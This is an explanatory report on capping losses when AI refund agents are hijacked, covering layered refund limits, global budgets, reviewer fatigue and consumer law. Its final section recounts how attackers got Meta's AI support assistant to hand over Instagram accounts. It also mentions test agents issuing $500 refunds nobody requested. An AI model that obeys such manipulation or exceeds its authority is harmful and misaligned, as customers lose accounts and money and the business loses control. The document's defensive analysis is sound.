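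Correct balances still don't prevent every duplicate refund. Suppose the $50 refund was for a broken lamp. Order A has another $40 available, so the customer may persuade the agent to refund part of the lamp again. The shop needs a record of which items it has refunded, as well as how much.

A customer may also dispute the payment with their bank while asking the agent for a refund. Adyen subtracts chargebacks, which are disputed money the bank has taken back, from the amount available to refund, so a €10 payment with a €3 chargeback has €7 left. But a dispute in progress may not yet have reduced this amount. Stripe warns that a customer who paid directly from a bank account can receive the money twice if the shop issues a refund while the bank is opening a dispute. The gate should refuse refunds on disputed payments and leave them to staff. It can't prevent a customer from opening a dispute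 after the refund, though its records may help the shop contest the dispute.

### Credits, discounts and replacements

An agent may also have tools for issuing store credit, discounts or replacement goods. If only refunds count toward the ceiling, an attacker who has already received $150 can ask for $200 in store credit. A similar shift happened without a ceiling in Anthropic's office shop, where discounts fell but refunds and store credits rose.

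All of these tools should therefore reserve money from the same running total. Store credit can count at face value and a replacement at its selling price. A discount on the current order counts as the amount it takes off. A percentage discount on a future order has no fixed value, so the shop should set a maximum for it and reserve that amount.

Suppose the agent at the invented shop has refunded $90 on order A, and the customer then asks for a replacement for a $70 lamp from order B. Only $60 of the session's limit remains, so the gate blocks the replacement and the agent escalates the request. If the customer asks for $45 in store credit instead, the gate allows it, which leaves $15.

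When a replacement or credit makes up for a problem with an order, it should reduce that order's refundable balance. If staff approve the $70 lamp, the balance on order B should fall from $200 to $130. Otherwise, the customer could keep the replacement and later get the original price back too.

Payment platforms can't be relied on to do all of this. In the Shopify forum post *Shopify returnProcess over refunding to Store Credit*, a developer, lance_frate, describes trying to give a customer more store credit than they had paid for an order. Shopify rejected the request, even with over-refunding turned on. That limit applies to each order separately, so it doesn't track the total an agent gives away across several orders in a session.

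When Amazon Pay rejects a refund, it advises the shop to compensate the customer in another way, such as with store credit. But it also says a refund can fail because the customer has already recovered the money through a claim or a chargeback. An agent that automatically replaced every failed refund with store credit could pay such a customer twice, so the gate should block the credit until staff know why the refund failed.

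## What bounds the loss when an attacker opens many sessions?

A session ceiling limits what an attacker can take in one conversation, but the attacker can start another. Order B at the invented shop still has $200 to refund. An attacker who takes $150 in one session and $50 in the next gets the full $200, even though the gate enforced its $150 ceiling correctly both times. To limit the loss across sessions, the shop needs totals that don't reset when a new chat opens.

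### Limits that outlast the session

The gate can keep a running total for anything the shop's records identify, such as an order, a customer or a payment card. Let *Lᵢ* be one of these limits and *Tᵢ* the total already counted against it. A refund of *a* goes through only if

*a* ≤ *Lᵢ* − *Tᵢ* for every limit *i*.

The gate then adds *a* to all the totals in the same indivisible step that updates the session's total.

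The invented shop might use these limits:

| What the limit covers | Most the agent may refund | Period |
|---|---|---|
| One order | $150, or the refundable balance if lower | No expiry |
| One session | $150 | The conversation |
| One customer account | $300 | 30 days |
| One payment card | $300 | 30 days |
| One device or delivery address | $450 | 30 days |
| All sessions together | $5,000 | One hour |

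Each order needs its own limit because its refundable balance can be far above the session ceiling. Without one, an attacker could drain a $1,000 order by collecting $150 in each of six sessions and $100 in a seventh. With a $150 limit on the order, the attacker gets nothing more after the first session, and staff decide whether to refund the other $850. Opening a new account doesn't help, because the order belongs to the old one. The attacker can instead place many small orders, and then the limits on customers and cards matter.

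### The same idea on a bank card

Contactless cards already have limits that apply across several payments. Anyone who finds a lost card can tap it without knowing the PIN, so EU rules from 2018 limit how much a bank may let through before the holder has to authenticate, usually by entering the PIN. Under *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, each payment can be at most €50. Either the total since the holder last authenticated must also be no more than €150, or the number of consecutive payments must be no more than five.

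With only the €50 limit, a thief could spend €1,000 in 20 taps. A limit of five taps caps the loss at €250. The €150 total covers "previous" payments, so, read literally, it lets someone who has already spent €150 tap for another €50. The shop's gate avoids this by including the pending refund in the total.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) says the count covers only payments that banks executed, so a declined tap doesn't use any of it up. A refund gate should also leave out requests it refused, or an attacker could exhaust a limit just by making them, but it still has to count pending refunds.

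The contactless total returns to zero when the holder authenticates, which a thief without the PIN can't do, but a session's total resets whenever anyone opens a new chat. The shop's other limits should therefore reset only with time or when a member of staff resets them. Asking for a PIN or a one-time code would stop some impostors, but a customer who cheats from their own account can pass any identity check.

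The UK has moved away from fixed amounts. Until March 2026, its banks had to ask for a PIN after £300 or five taps, and no single payment could exceed £100, according to Retail Systems' *Contactless card limits scrapped*. Under *Article 11 Contactless payments at point of sale* (2026), from the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, a bank can now skip the check on any contactless payment it identifies as low-risk. The banks' trade body, UK Finance, says most consumers won't see an immediate change. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the regulator's guidance treats a significant rise in fraud as a possible sign that a bank is using the exemption for payments that don't qualify.

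Banks can make that judgement because they have years of data on stolen cards. A shop that has just given its agent a refund tool has no comparable data, so fixed amounts suit it better for now.

### What new accounts get past

Suppose an attacker has a method that always works and as many $150 orders as they need. The shop's limits would then work as follows:

| Session | What the attacker uses | Result | Total taken |
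|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Account 1, card 1, phone 1 | $150 | $150 |
| 2 | The same | $150 | $300 |
| 3 | The same | Refused (customer and card limits) | $300 |
| 4 | Account 2, card 1, phone 1 | Refused (card limit) | $300 |
| 5 | Account 2, card 2, phone 1 | $150 | $450 |
| 6 | Account 3, card 3, phone 1 | Refused (device limit) | $450 |
| 7 | Account 3, card 3, phone 2, new address | $150 | $600 |

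Opening a new account may take only an email address, but getting another card, phone and delivery address takes money and effort. Limits tied to these details therefore make each attempt more expensive, which raises the refund ceiling at which an attacker breaks even. They don't cap the total loss, because an attacker who keeps replacing all of them can continue indefinitely.

Some fraudsters do change both identity and device. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ypsilanti Man Sentenced to Fifty Months in Prison for Online Refund Scheme* (2025) describes a Michigan man who, with his brother, bought goods from hundreds of online shops under false identities and claimed refunds without returning them. FBI agents found more than 40 phones and 30 tablets in his home, each labelled with the details of a different identity.

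Linking accounts can still hinder a fraudster. *Return to sender* (Button, Cross and colleagues, 2026), a study of refund-fraud forums, quotes a user whose orders the furniture shop Wayfair kept cancelling, even after the user had made a new account, waited two months, and changed the email address, delivery address and payment card. The post doesn't reveal which signal identified the user. Stripe suggests looking for device fingerprints that several accounts share and for IP addresses that earlier abusers used.

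Limits on shared details, such as a delivery address, can also block honest customers. If 300 students in a hall of residence share one address, a refund limit of $450 a month for that address would allow an average of $1.50 per student. A shop could exempt such addresses, or have staff review requests above the limit.

The hardest case for all these limits is a fraud service that works through real customers. Amazon's *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in April against RBK, alleges that buyers ordered goods from their own accounts and then gave RBK their passwords. RBK allegedly posed as each buyer, persuaded Amazon's staff to issue a refund, and charged a fee of 15% to 30%. A hundred clients would bring a hundred real accounts, with different cards and home addresses, and none would need to exceed a per-customer limit.

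The same party logged in to the accounts. Amazon says it connected many of the refunds through login details, including internet addresses in Kazakhstan. But a login's apparent location isn't dependable. When an investigator working for Amazon's lawyers hired RBK, the login appeared to come from Tennessee.

### How large and how fast the trade is

Trade bodies' figures on organised fraud deserve some caution. In 2023 the National Retail Federation (NRF), which represents American retailers, had to withdraw a claim that organised crime caused nearly half of the industry's inventory losses (Morris, 2023). In the NRF's *Rethinking return fraud in retail* (2026), the head of Happy Returns attributes nearly one in five fraudulent orders to organised networks. That figure comes from the data of Happy Returns itself, which sells fraud checks. Even if it is right, four in five fraudulent orders come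 from people acting on their own.

Nobody has a good estimate of total losses either. Button and colleagues applied different return and fraud rates to UK online sales and got annual losses ranging from £317 million to £5.76 billion.

Court cases give firmer evidence about particular groups. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a service called Ressu Refunds obtained $6 million in fraudulent refunds between June 2021 and April 2023. The department's *Members of “Noir’s Luxury Refunds” Telegram Channel Sentenced to Prison* (2026) describes a group whose channel once had over 5,900 followers. Its members manipulated customer-service staff and recruited some as insiders.

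These groups were slower than an attack on an AI agent might be. Ressu's total works out at roughly $270,000 a month, spread over many retailers. Amazon's complaint quotes a forum post in which RBK's administrator boasted of processing over 900 orders in ten months, or about three a day. The groups mostly had to deceive human staff, who can deal with only a few customers at once. An AI agent can hold thousands of conversations at once, so a working method could cost a company much more in its first night. This is an inference from how the software works, and none of these cases involved losses that fast.

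The sums fraudsters usually seek are also well above a $150 ceiling. Button and colleagues found a median of $1,032 among 654 refunds that forum users claimed to have obtained. They call this weak evidence because fraudsters like to boast. If the figure is even roughly right, most of these refunds would have to go to staff at the invented shop, and the fraudsters would again have to deceive a person.

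### What the order check adds

The gate refunds only paid orders, so an attacker can't profit from a clever script without first buying something. The attacker's gain is the goods they keep after the refund.

Amazon's investigator tested this as a buyer, ordering a handheld games device for $212.18 including tax and paying RBK $100 in bitcoin. RBK told Amazon that the device had never arrived and sent a police report, and an employee approved the refund. A dishonest buyer would have got the device for $100 and would have had to sell it to get any cash.

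The check also limits how fast an attack can grow. To collect $300,000 at $150 a time, attackers need 2,000 orders worth at least $150 each. Someone with $3,000 can place 20 such orders and then has to wait for the refunds before placing more. If the refunds take ten days to arrive, that person can get only about $9,000 in refunds a month. A sudden rush would therefore have to come mostly from people who already have recent orders. The shop can shrink that group by letting the agent refund only orders from, say, the past 30 days.

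When a refund returns the customer's own money, the shop's loss depends on what the goods cost it and whether the customer would otherwise have paid. If goods that sell for $150 cost the shop $90, each refund leaves it $90 out of pocket. It also loses the $60 profit, but only if the customer would otherwise have paid. On those figures, 2,000 refunds would cost the shop between $180,000 and $300,000.

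Delivery records can help too. In another of Amazon's examples, a customer ordered two graphics cards for $2,054.43 in April 2023 and received a full refund the next day. The cards arrived four days after the refund. A gate that checked delivery status could have blocked the refund while the cards were still on their way.

### One budget for all sessions

The global budget limits total refunds across all sessions. The gate adds every refund to the same total, whoever asks for it, so an attacker can't get past the limit by opening new accounts.

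Suppose a method of hijacking the agent that always works appears on a forum at midnight, and the shop's staff arrive at eight. By then, people have used it in 2,000 sessions to request $150 each. Without a global budget, the shop has refunded $300,000. With a global budget of $5,000 an hour, the gate allows at most $40,000 in refunds over the eight hours. The attackers get less than that, because honest refunds use some of the same budget.

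The calculation assumes that the gate adds up the previous 60 minutes of refunds whenever it gets a request. If the budget instead resets on the hour, the eight hours from 11:30 p.m. to 7:30 a.m. fall in nine clock hours, and the limit for the night rises to $45,000.

The limit is the same however many attackers there are. The security company Palo Alto Networks used language models to help devise a hypothetical case in which criminals' automated shopping agents make 10,000 false returns in an hour, before anyone at the retailer gets to work. At $150 each, the returns would come to $1.5 million, but the invented shop would still pay no more than $5,000.

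This shop could set a much tighter budget. If a quarter of its 10,000 monthly sessions end in a refund, averaging $60, it refunds $150,000 a month, or about $208 an hour. A budget of $1,000 an hour would leave plenty of room for busy periods and limit the loss on the bad night to $8,000. The shop would need to raise the budget for the weeks after Christmas, when many people return presents.

An hourly budget works badly against slow losses. Even a budget of $1,000 an hour permits $24,000 a day, nearly five times the shop's usual $5,000. The software fault in the earlier example, which refunds $40 too much in every session, would bring the shop's refunds to about $763 an hour, still within the budget. A second budget of $10,000 a day would stop the refunds after about 13 hours and cut the day's loss from $13,300 to about $7,300.

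But a daily budget won't stop a patient fraudster either. Three refunds a day at $150, the pace RBK's administrator described, add $450 to the usual $5,000. The shop would barely notice the increase, and any budget tight enough to block it would constantly block honest customers. Against fraud at that pace, the shop has to rely on its limits for customers, cards and devices, and on investigators who look for connections between accounts.

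### Exhausting the budget on purpose

Anyone who can get refunds can use up the global budget, and honest customers then have to wait for staff. Fraudsters may do this as a side effect, but a competitor or someone with a grudge could do it deliberately.

With a $150 ceiling and an hourly budget of $5,000, about 33 refunds use up the budget. If each try costs $3 and succeeds 2% of the time, the saboteur needs about 1,667 tries, which cost $5,000. But the saboteur receives $5,000 in refunds, so the sabotage costs nothing overall. A saboteur with enough orders could use genuine returns, without deceiving the agent.

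For the invented shop, the harm to honest customers is modest. The shop usually has about 111 sessions in eight hours. If a quarter of them would have ended in a refund, about 28 customers would wait until morning, while the shop would avoid up to $260,000 in refunds. A company with a hundred times as many conversations would keep about 2,800 customers waiting, and an attacker who came back every night could damage its reputation.

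One remedy is to keep part of the budget for refunds that are harder to fake. The shop might reserve $2,000 of the $5,000 for long-standing customers who have rarely asked for refunds. A rush of new accounts would then exhaust only the other $3,000. But a fraudster can also have a good history. Button and colleagues quote a forum user who had a nine-year-old Amazon account with no refunds and wondered whether that would make a false claim easy.

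It would be safer to pay out only for returns that the shop's own warehouse has opened and checked. A scan by the delivery company isn't enough, because some fraudsters send back empty boxes or alter the labels so the parcel goes astray.

### Responses short of a shutdown

The gate doesn't have to pay normally until the budget runs out and then stop. It can become stricter as refunds rise.

When the shop has used half of its hourly budget, the gate could lower the session ceiling from $150 to $50. The remaining $2,500 would then cover 50 refunds instead of 16, so more customers with small claims would get their money at once. An attacker who spends $3 per try and succeeds 2% of the time would lose money at the lower ceiling. But the change would do little against a method that always works. At the bad night's rate of 250 sessions an hour, attackers could still request $12,500 and exhaust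 the budget.

Delayed payment is more useful in that case. The agent accepts the refund request, the gate reserves the money, and the payment goes out the next morning unless staff cancel it. Card refunds often take days to arrive, so many honest customers would hardly notice. A delay may also slow the spread of the method, because nobody could post proof of payment before the next morning. Happy Returns recommends a similar approach in its interview with the NRF. Under that approach, most shoppers get an immediate refund, while staff review a small number of flagged returns before the retailer pays.

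The shop could also suspend only one kind of refund. If most of the unusual requests concern parcels that supposedly never arrived, the agent could pass all such claims to staff and keep refunding returns the warehouse has received. The gate should sort requests by the shop's own records, not by the reason the agent supplies.

Finally, if the budget runs out two hours in a row, the gate could stop all automatic refunds until a member of staff turns them back on. On the bad night, this would cut the shop's maximum payout from $40,000 to $10,000. It would also make sabotage easier, because an attacker could shut down refunds until morning by using up the budget for two hours. The shop can limit the harm by delaying refunds instead of refusing them, so that honest customers still get their money once staff have reviewed their requests.

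## How high should the ceiling be, and who decides above it?

The $150 session ceiling at the invented shop is an assumption. A company choosing its own ceiling faces a trade-off, because raising it leaves staff with fewer legitimate refunds to handle but increases the loss from each hijacked session. The break-even ceiling, at which the average attack earns nothing, is a useful reference point, but it excludes staff costs and depends on the attacker's costs, which the company can only guess.

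### Comparing two ceilings at a time

A company can choose a ceiling in four steps:

1. Find the distribution of legitimate refunds, meaning what share of them are at most $50, at most $100 and so on.
2. Work out what it costs to have a member of staff decide one request.
3. Estimate how many hijacks will succeed in a month.
4. Start with a low ceiling, and raise it only while the saving on escalations exceeds the extra money that hijackers could take.

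Let *N* be the number of legitimate requests a month, *F*(*L*) the share of them that are no larger than *L*, *k* the cost of an escalation and *H* the number of hijacks. Raising the ceiling from *L*₁ to *L*₂ is worthwhile if

*kN*[*F*(*L*₂) − *F*(*L*₁)] > *H*(*L*₂ − *L*₁).

Suppose a busier shop gets 10,000 legitimate refund requests a month, each in its own session. Of these, 80% are for at most $50, 93% for at most $150 and 99% for at most $500. Each escalation costs $6 for about 12 minutes of work at $30 an hour. The shop expects 40 hijacks a month and assumes each one takes the full ceiling amount.

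| Session ceiling | Escalations | Cost of escalations | Exposure to hijacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 2,000 | $12,000 | $2,000 | $14,000 |
| $150 | 700 | $4,200 | $6,000 | $10,200 |
| $500 | 100 | $600 | $20,000 | $20,600 |

Raising the ceiling from $50 to $150 saves $7,800 and puts another $4,000 at risk, so it is worth doing. Raising it from $150 to $500 saves only $3,600, because few refunds are that large, and puts another $14,000 at risk, so the shop should stop at $150.

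The inputs don't have to be precise. With these refunds and this staff cost, $150 is the best of the three ceilings for any number of hijacks from 11 to 77. With 40 hijacks, it remains the best as long as an escalation costs between about $3.10 and $23.

The shop should also try ceilings between these three, because prices cluster. If 200 of the 600 requests between $150 and $500 are for an item that costs $159, a $160 ceiling saves another $1,200 and exposes only $400 more.

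The distribution should come from refunds that staff approved before the agent took over. If the shop uses the agent's own refunds, the figures will stop at the agent's existing ceiling. The number of hijacks is the least reliable input. Forty hijacks could result from 2,000 attempts with a 2% success rate, or from about 230 attempts at TACT-Bench's average success rate of 17.3%.

### Why a fixed number of hijacks flatters high ceilings

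The table uses 40 hijacks for every ceiling, but an attack that earns nothing under a $150 ceiling may be worth repeating under a $500 one. If the shop counted its 40 hijacks under a $150 ceiling, it should expect more under a higher one. With 120 hijacks, the exposure at $500 would be $60,000 instead of $20,000.

The same assumption makes the $50 ceiling look slightly worse than it is, since fewer attackers would try to hijack sessions for so little. But in this example, even if a $50 ceiling ended hijacking altogether, the escalations would cost $12,000, more than the $10,200 total cost of the $150 ceiling.

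UK regulators have considered the same effect with bank cards. Payment Expert's *Not even the sky is the (contactless) limit* (2025) describes a scenario in which banks raise the limit on a single contactless payment from £100 to £150 and the cumulative limit from £300 to £450. The FCA calculated that this 50% increase could raise the rate of contactless fraud by as much as 131% if banks and fraudsters behaved as they had in 2021. It regards this as a worst case. UK Finance also warned that a higher limit might encourage card theft and would bring little economic benefit, since the great majority of payments are already well below £100.

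### Raising the ceiling on evidence

European rules for online card payments tie the limit to measured fraud. According to the EBA's *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)*, a payment company may skip the usual identity check on payments of up to €100 if its fraud rate is at most 0.13%, and on payments of up to €250 if the rate is at most 0.06%. The rate covers all its online card payments, so a company can't qualify by counting only the safer ones. The FCA's *Contactless Payment Limits* (2025) explains that under a similar UK rule, a company that exceeds the permitted rate must notify the regulator and stop using the exemption until its fraud falls.

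A shop could treat its agent the same way, raising the ceiling when losses are low and lowering it when they aren't. OpenAI similarly advises companies to consider expanding an agent's capabilities as they gain evidence that its limits work. But a shop has more trouble measuring its losses than a bank does, because the owner of a stolen card usually complains, while a customer who gets a refund by deception doesn't.

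Investigating a random sample of refunds in depth would help if the shop sampled from the range where hijacks are most likely. With a $150 ceiling, the busier shop's agent pays about 9,340 refunds a month, including the 40 hijacks. A random 200 of them would contain fewer than one hijack on average. If the shop samples 200 only from refunds between $50 and $150, the range that includes attackers seeking the maximum, it can expect about six, though the investigators would still have to recognise them.

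### Ceilings that vary with the customer

A single ceiling applies equally to a customer of ten years and one who joined this morning. The shop would escalate fewer honest requests if it gave the older account a ceiling of $500 and the new one $50. However, an attacker can get the higher ceiling by building up an account's history or buying an established account.

Suppose accounts more than two years old get a $500 ceiling. An attacker buys one for $15, the opening price that Sun and colleagues found for a stolen Amazon account, and uses it to place orders with their own card. Ten tries at $3 each bring the attacker's total cost to $45. If each try has a 2% chance of success, the ten tries bring in $100 on average, for a profit of $55. At a $150 ceiling, they would bring in only $30, for a loss of $15.

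The shop can keep most of the benefit by limiting how often the higher ceiling applies. If the ceiling is $500 for an account's first refund conversation in 90 days and $150 for the rest, the ten tries bring in $37, and the attacker loses $8. An honest customer with one large claim still gets an immediate refund. This fits OpenAI's preference for temporary grants of authority over permanent ones.

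Order value is a poor basis for a higher ceiling because the attacker chooses what to order. A customer's past claims are a better basis, but an attacker can build a clean record by shopping honestly for a while, and an honest customer who has received three broken lamps may look worse than a fraudster. The shop should therefore count only claims that turned out to be false.

A safer basis for a higher ceiling is the fact that the shop's warehouse has opened and checked the return, whatever the customer's reputation.

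A limit that depends on the reason for a refund is weaker if the agent supplies that reason. *How AI Agents Handle Refunds and Returns*, a guide from the voice-agent vendor Simba Voice, suggests limits of $50 for ordinary returns and $100 for shipping problems that are clearly the company's fault. Its sample code enforces both limits but takes the reason from the agent's tool call. A hijacked agent can give "shipping_issue" as the reason for any refund, so the limit on an attacker is $100 for every refund.

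### Limits that companies publish

Most published figures for agents are suggestions or sample code. In *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*, a post on Shopify's developer forum, a developer proposes a limit of $200 or the value of the order, with an automatic pause after a series of errors. AWS uses $500 in one example and $1,000 in another. It chose those figures to show how its rules work, and copying them could be expensive for a shop. For the busier shop, a $500 ceiling costs $10,400 a month more than a $150 one, even if the number of hijacks stays the same.

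Some human staff have much more discretion. The luxury hotel chain Ritz-Carlton lets every employee spend up to a set amount per guest, per incident, to fix a problem. *Empowerment Lesson From the Ritz-Carlton*, by the customer-service speaker Shep Hyken, gives the amount as $2,000. An employee who wants to spend more needs the general manager's permission, according to the Ritz-Carlton Leadership Center's *The Power of Empowerment* (2019). Employees rarely spend the full amount, and the average is much lower.

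The hotel can afford this policy because employees who could spend $2,000 choose to spend far less. It would also soon notice a receptionist who gave $2,000 to every guest. A company shouldn't copy the policy for an agent, because in a hijacked session the attacker chooses how much to spend.

The hotel's experience is an argument against very low ceilings. *Owning the complaint*, an article in the builders' trade magazine JLC, quotes a Ritz-Carlton training executive who says that a complaint usually costs the hotel significantly less if staff settle it on the spot than if it reaches the general manager. Part of the difference must be that harder complaints are more likely to reach the manager. But an annoyed customer may also want more the longer the complaint goes on, and a $6 estimate based on staff time leaves that out.

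### Should customers know the ceiling?

Fortune (2024) reports that retailers don't like to publicise when they let customers keep an item and still get a refund, because they worry about abuse.

Secrecy gives a refund ceiling limited protection, because an attacker can find the figure by trial and error and then reveal it to others. The shop should therefore choose a ceiling it would accept even if it were public. It may still prefer not to advertise the exact figure, because doing so would invite people to claim just below it.

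Customers need to know what has happened to their request. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, tells businesses not to mislead customers or overstate what an AI agent can do. An agent that tells a customer "the most you can get is $150" presents the limit on its own authority as a limit on the customer's rights. It should explain that it can't approve the refund itself, that a member of staff will decide, and when to expect an answer.

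The agent should also avoid predicting the decision. Simba Voice advises developers to instruct the agent not to promise anything about whether staff will approve a larger refund. A broken promise annoys customers and may have legal consequences. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a legal essay, argues that courts should hold businesses to what their chatbots promise, under existing rules on employees and others who appear to have authority.

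### What the reviewer needs to see

Escalation helps only if the reviewer can reach a different conclusion from the agent. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary will probably agree with it, and in a hijacked session the attacker has in effect helped write that summary. In the replacement sofa case, a reviewer who checked the repair bookings would have found that no technician had visited.

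The review screen should therefore start with facts from the shop's own records:

- the amount of the proposed refund, the order it applies to and the payment method that will receive it
- what the customer paid, and any earlier refunds, credits, replacements or disputes on the order
- delivery and warehouse records
- the account's age, its earlier claims, and any other accounts that share its card, device or address

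OpenAI similarly recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, its target and its destination. The customer's own words can follow, labeled as a claim. The agent's summary should come last, if it appears at all.

The reviewer's decision also has to reach the payment system safely. Some support software lets the agent continue the conversation in the meantime. *Human in the Loop approvals for Fin Procedures* (Perrott) describes how Fin, an agent from the customer-service company Intercom, pauses at a critical step, then continues once a member of staff enters a decision. This is convenient for the customer, but a refund approval should go directly to the gate as a record that covers one order, one amount and one payment. If the gate relied on the agent to report that staff had approved the refund, an attacker could try to convince the agent that they had.

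### Tired reviewers and deceived ones

People who approve many requests in a row stop looking closely at them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used its coding agent. The agent asked for permission before running commands, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one request with a plainly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands and did no worse in long sessions.

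Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and they had a coding task to finish, whereas a refund reviewer's whole job is to review. Refund staff may well do better than 13.6%. But they probably also get worse over a session, which is another drawback of a low ceiling. The busier shop's staff would decide about 67 requests a day with a $50 ceiling and about 23 with a $150 one.

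The way a request is presented may also affect how carefully people review it. In ordinary use, people approved 97% of the coding agent's requests to run a command but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. Plans give people more to disagree with, so the gap can't be due to attention alone. Still, a refund reviewer will probably think harder if they have to write a reason than if they only have to click "approve".

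A shop can measure its reviewers' attention by borrowing Anthropic's method. It can add fake claims to the queue, use software to block any payment on them, and count how many the reviewers catch.

Convincing false evidence can deceive even an attentive reviewer. The Amazon employee who approved the refund for the games device had received a false police report from RBK. To detect the lie, the employee would have had to check with the delivery company or the police. Reading the agent's transcript more closely would not have helped, because the report came from outside the conversation.

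This shows a gap in the sizing example, which leaves out losses from refunds above the ceiling. Suppose fraudsters escalate 20 false claims of $1,000 each month and staff approve half of them. The shop loses $10,000 that way, compared with the $6,000 at risk through the agent.

Staff therefore need limits too. 4Hoteliers, a hotel trade site, describes a system that lets front-line staff spend up to $2,000 and managers up to $5,000. Some refund fraudsters have recruited insiders, so a second person should also check the records afterwards. The University of British Columbia separates the jobs of processing, approving and reconciling refunds, and has managers review the refund log at least weekly, according to UBC Finance.

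An automated check could help reviewers by flagging claims that conflict with the records. Fatigue doesn't affect it, but an attacker can try to fool it too, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### When the queue grows

The $6 estimate treats every escalation as if it cost the same, but a queue slows down sharply as it approaches the most that staff can handle. If a reviewer can decide *μ* requests a day and *λ* arrive, the average time from arrival to decision in the simplest queueing model is

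1 / (*μ* − *λ*) days.

The model assumes that requests arrive at random and that some take much longer to decide than others. A reviewer who spends six hours a day on refunds, at an average of 12 minutes each, can decide 30 a day. The busier shop's 700 escalations a month come to about 23 a day, so the average customer waits a little under an hour of working time. If escalations rise by 20%, to 28 a day, the wait rises to three hours, and at 30 a day the backlog grows without limit.

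An attacker could cause this for $21 a day, because seven extra requests at $3 each are enough. The shop can make flooding harder by accepting escalations only for paid orders and allowing each customer one open request at a time.

Managers with a growing backlog have some bad options. They can tell reviewers to work faster, which makes it easier to get a false claim approved. They can raise the agent's ceiling, which lets attackers take more just when the shop may be under attack. Or they can have the software approve any request that has waited too long, but then an attacker only has to keep the queue full. Coding tools are more sensibly designed to become stricter when something looks wrong. If Anthropic's automated check blocks three of a coding agent's actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, it goes back to asking the user about each action.

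The shop would do better to sort the queue so that simple cases don't wait behind ones that need investigating. Staff can decide in a minute or two on a return that the warehouse has already checked. If the backlog persists, the shop needs more reviewers.

### Honest customers who have to wait

At a $150 ceiling, 7% of the busier shop's honest customers wait for a person to review their refunds. These customers have the most money at stake, and one who is owed $400 may need it to buy a replacement.

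The shop can put a price on that wait. If it thinks each delay costs $10 in lost goodwill, an escalation costs $16 instead of $6. Raising the ceiling from $150 to $500 then saves $9,600, still less than the $14,000 it adds in exposure. Raising the ceiling would be worthwhile for a shop that values each customer's wait at more than about $17, at least if the number of hijacks stayed at 40. But that shop might do better to spend some of that money on faster reviews.

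The ceiling doesn't reduce what the business owes the customer. The CMA says UK consumer law is the same whether a customer deals with a person or an AI agent, and the business is responsible for what its agent does, even if another company built it. Customers keep their right to a refund for faulty goods and, in many cases, for goods they have changed their minds about, along with anything extra the shop's terms promise. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

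The CMA also warns businesses not to make it difficult for customers to exercise their rights, which an unanswered escalation could do. Because time limits differ by type of refund, the shop should record the legal deadline with each escalated request and have staff decide the most urgent ones first.

A ceiling can shortchange an honest customer less obviously if the agent pays up to its limit and closes the case, much as some agents in the Skilder tests issued $500 refunds that nobody had requested. Under a $150 ceiling, a customer with a valid $200 claim would lose $50. The CMA wants someone with appropriate experience to review refund conversations regularly and check that the amounts are right. Those reviews should include refunds at or just below the ceiling and requests that the agent refused without escalating, since those customers may never have reached a person.

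## What can a hijacked agent still do under a refund ceiling?

Under a refund ceiling, a hijacked agent can still give a stranger control of a customer's account, promise a discount in writing, or reveal another customer's address. None of these adds to the refund total, so lowering the ceiling doesn't prevent them, and a company needs other limits as well. The agent can also issue refunds that the customer doesn't deserve, as long as they are small enough to stay under the ceiling.

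### The Instagram takeovers

In the spring of 2026, attackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over other people's Instagram accounts. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first report of the attacks, says Meta had announced in March that it was extending the assistant to all Facebook and Instagram accounts, with the power to reset passwords. An attacker would claim to own an account and give the assistant a new email address for it. The attacker could then use that address to set a new password, locking out the owner.

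The hackers claimed they could resell the short usernames they had taken for more than half a million dollars, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Other victims included the retailer Sephora and a senior member of the US Space Force. Someone also posted pro-Iranian messages on the Obama White House's old account. Meta confirmed that hack but disputed that the attackers had used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

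Meta reported to the state of Maine that the breach affected 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). The notice dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, but gives no end date for the takeovers. They may have started earlier, since Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites 404 Media's finding that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March.

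The true number of stolen accounts could be lower than 20,000, because some of the people who reset passwords may have been the real owners. According to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*, Meta counted accounts that had a password reset through the tool, had no two-factor authentication and had probably been accessed by a hacker. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports from internal Meta documents that about 34,000 accounts were affected, of which 20,000 were breached and more than 3,500 lost their usernames. The 14,000 that weren't breached may be accounts where an attacker triggered a reset but couldn't log in.

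### Was the assistant to blame?

In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta says the assistant "functioned as intended". It blames a bug in "a separate code path", which failed to check that the email address someone gave was the one on the account. As a result, the system sent password reset links to strangers.

Many outsiders blamed the assistant. Krebs on Security quotes Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, as saying that chatbots are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to trick. The hackers and Meta describe the fault slightly differently. In the hackers' video, the assistant appeared to add a new address to the account, while Meta says a link was sent to an address that was never on it.

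Outsiders could see the conversations but not the code behind them, so they can't tell whether Meta or the critics are right. If Meta is right, the attackers hardly had to persuade the model, because the code that should have refused them failed; if the critics are right, the model made a decision that no existing code could overrule. A working check outside the model would have stopped the takeovers in either case, so the dispute makes little difference to how a company should design its limits.

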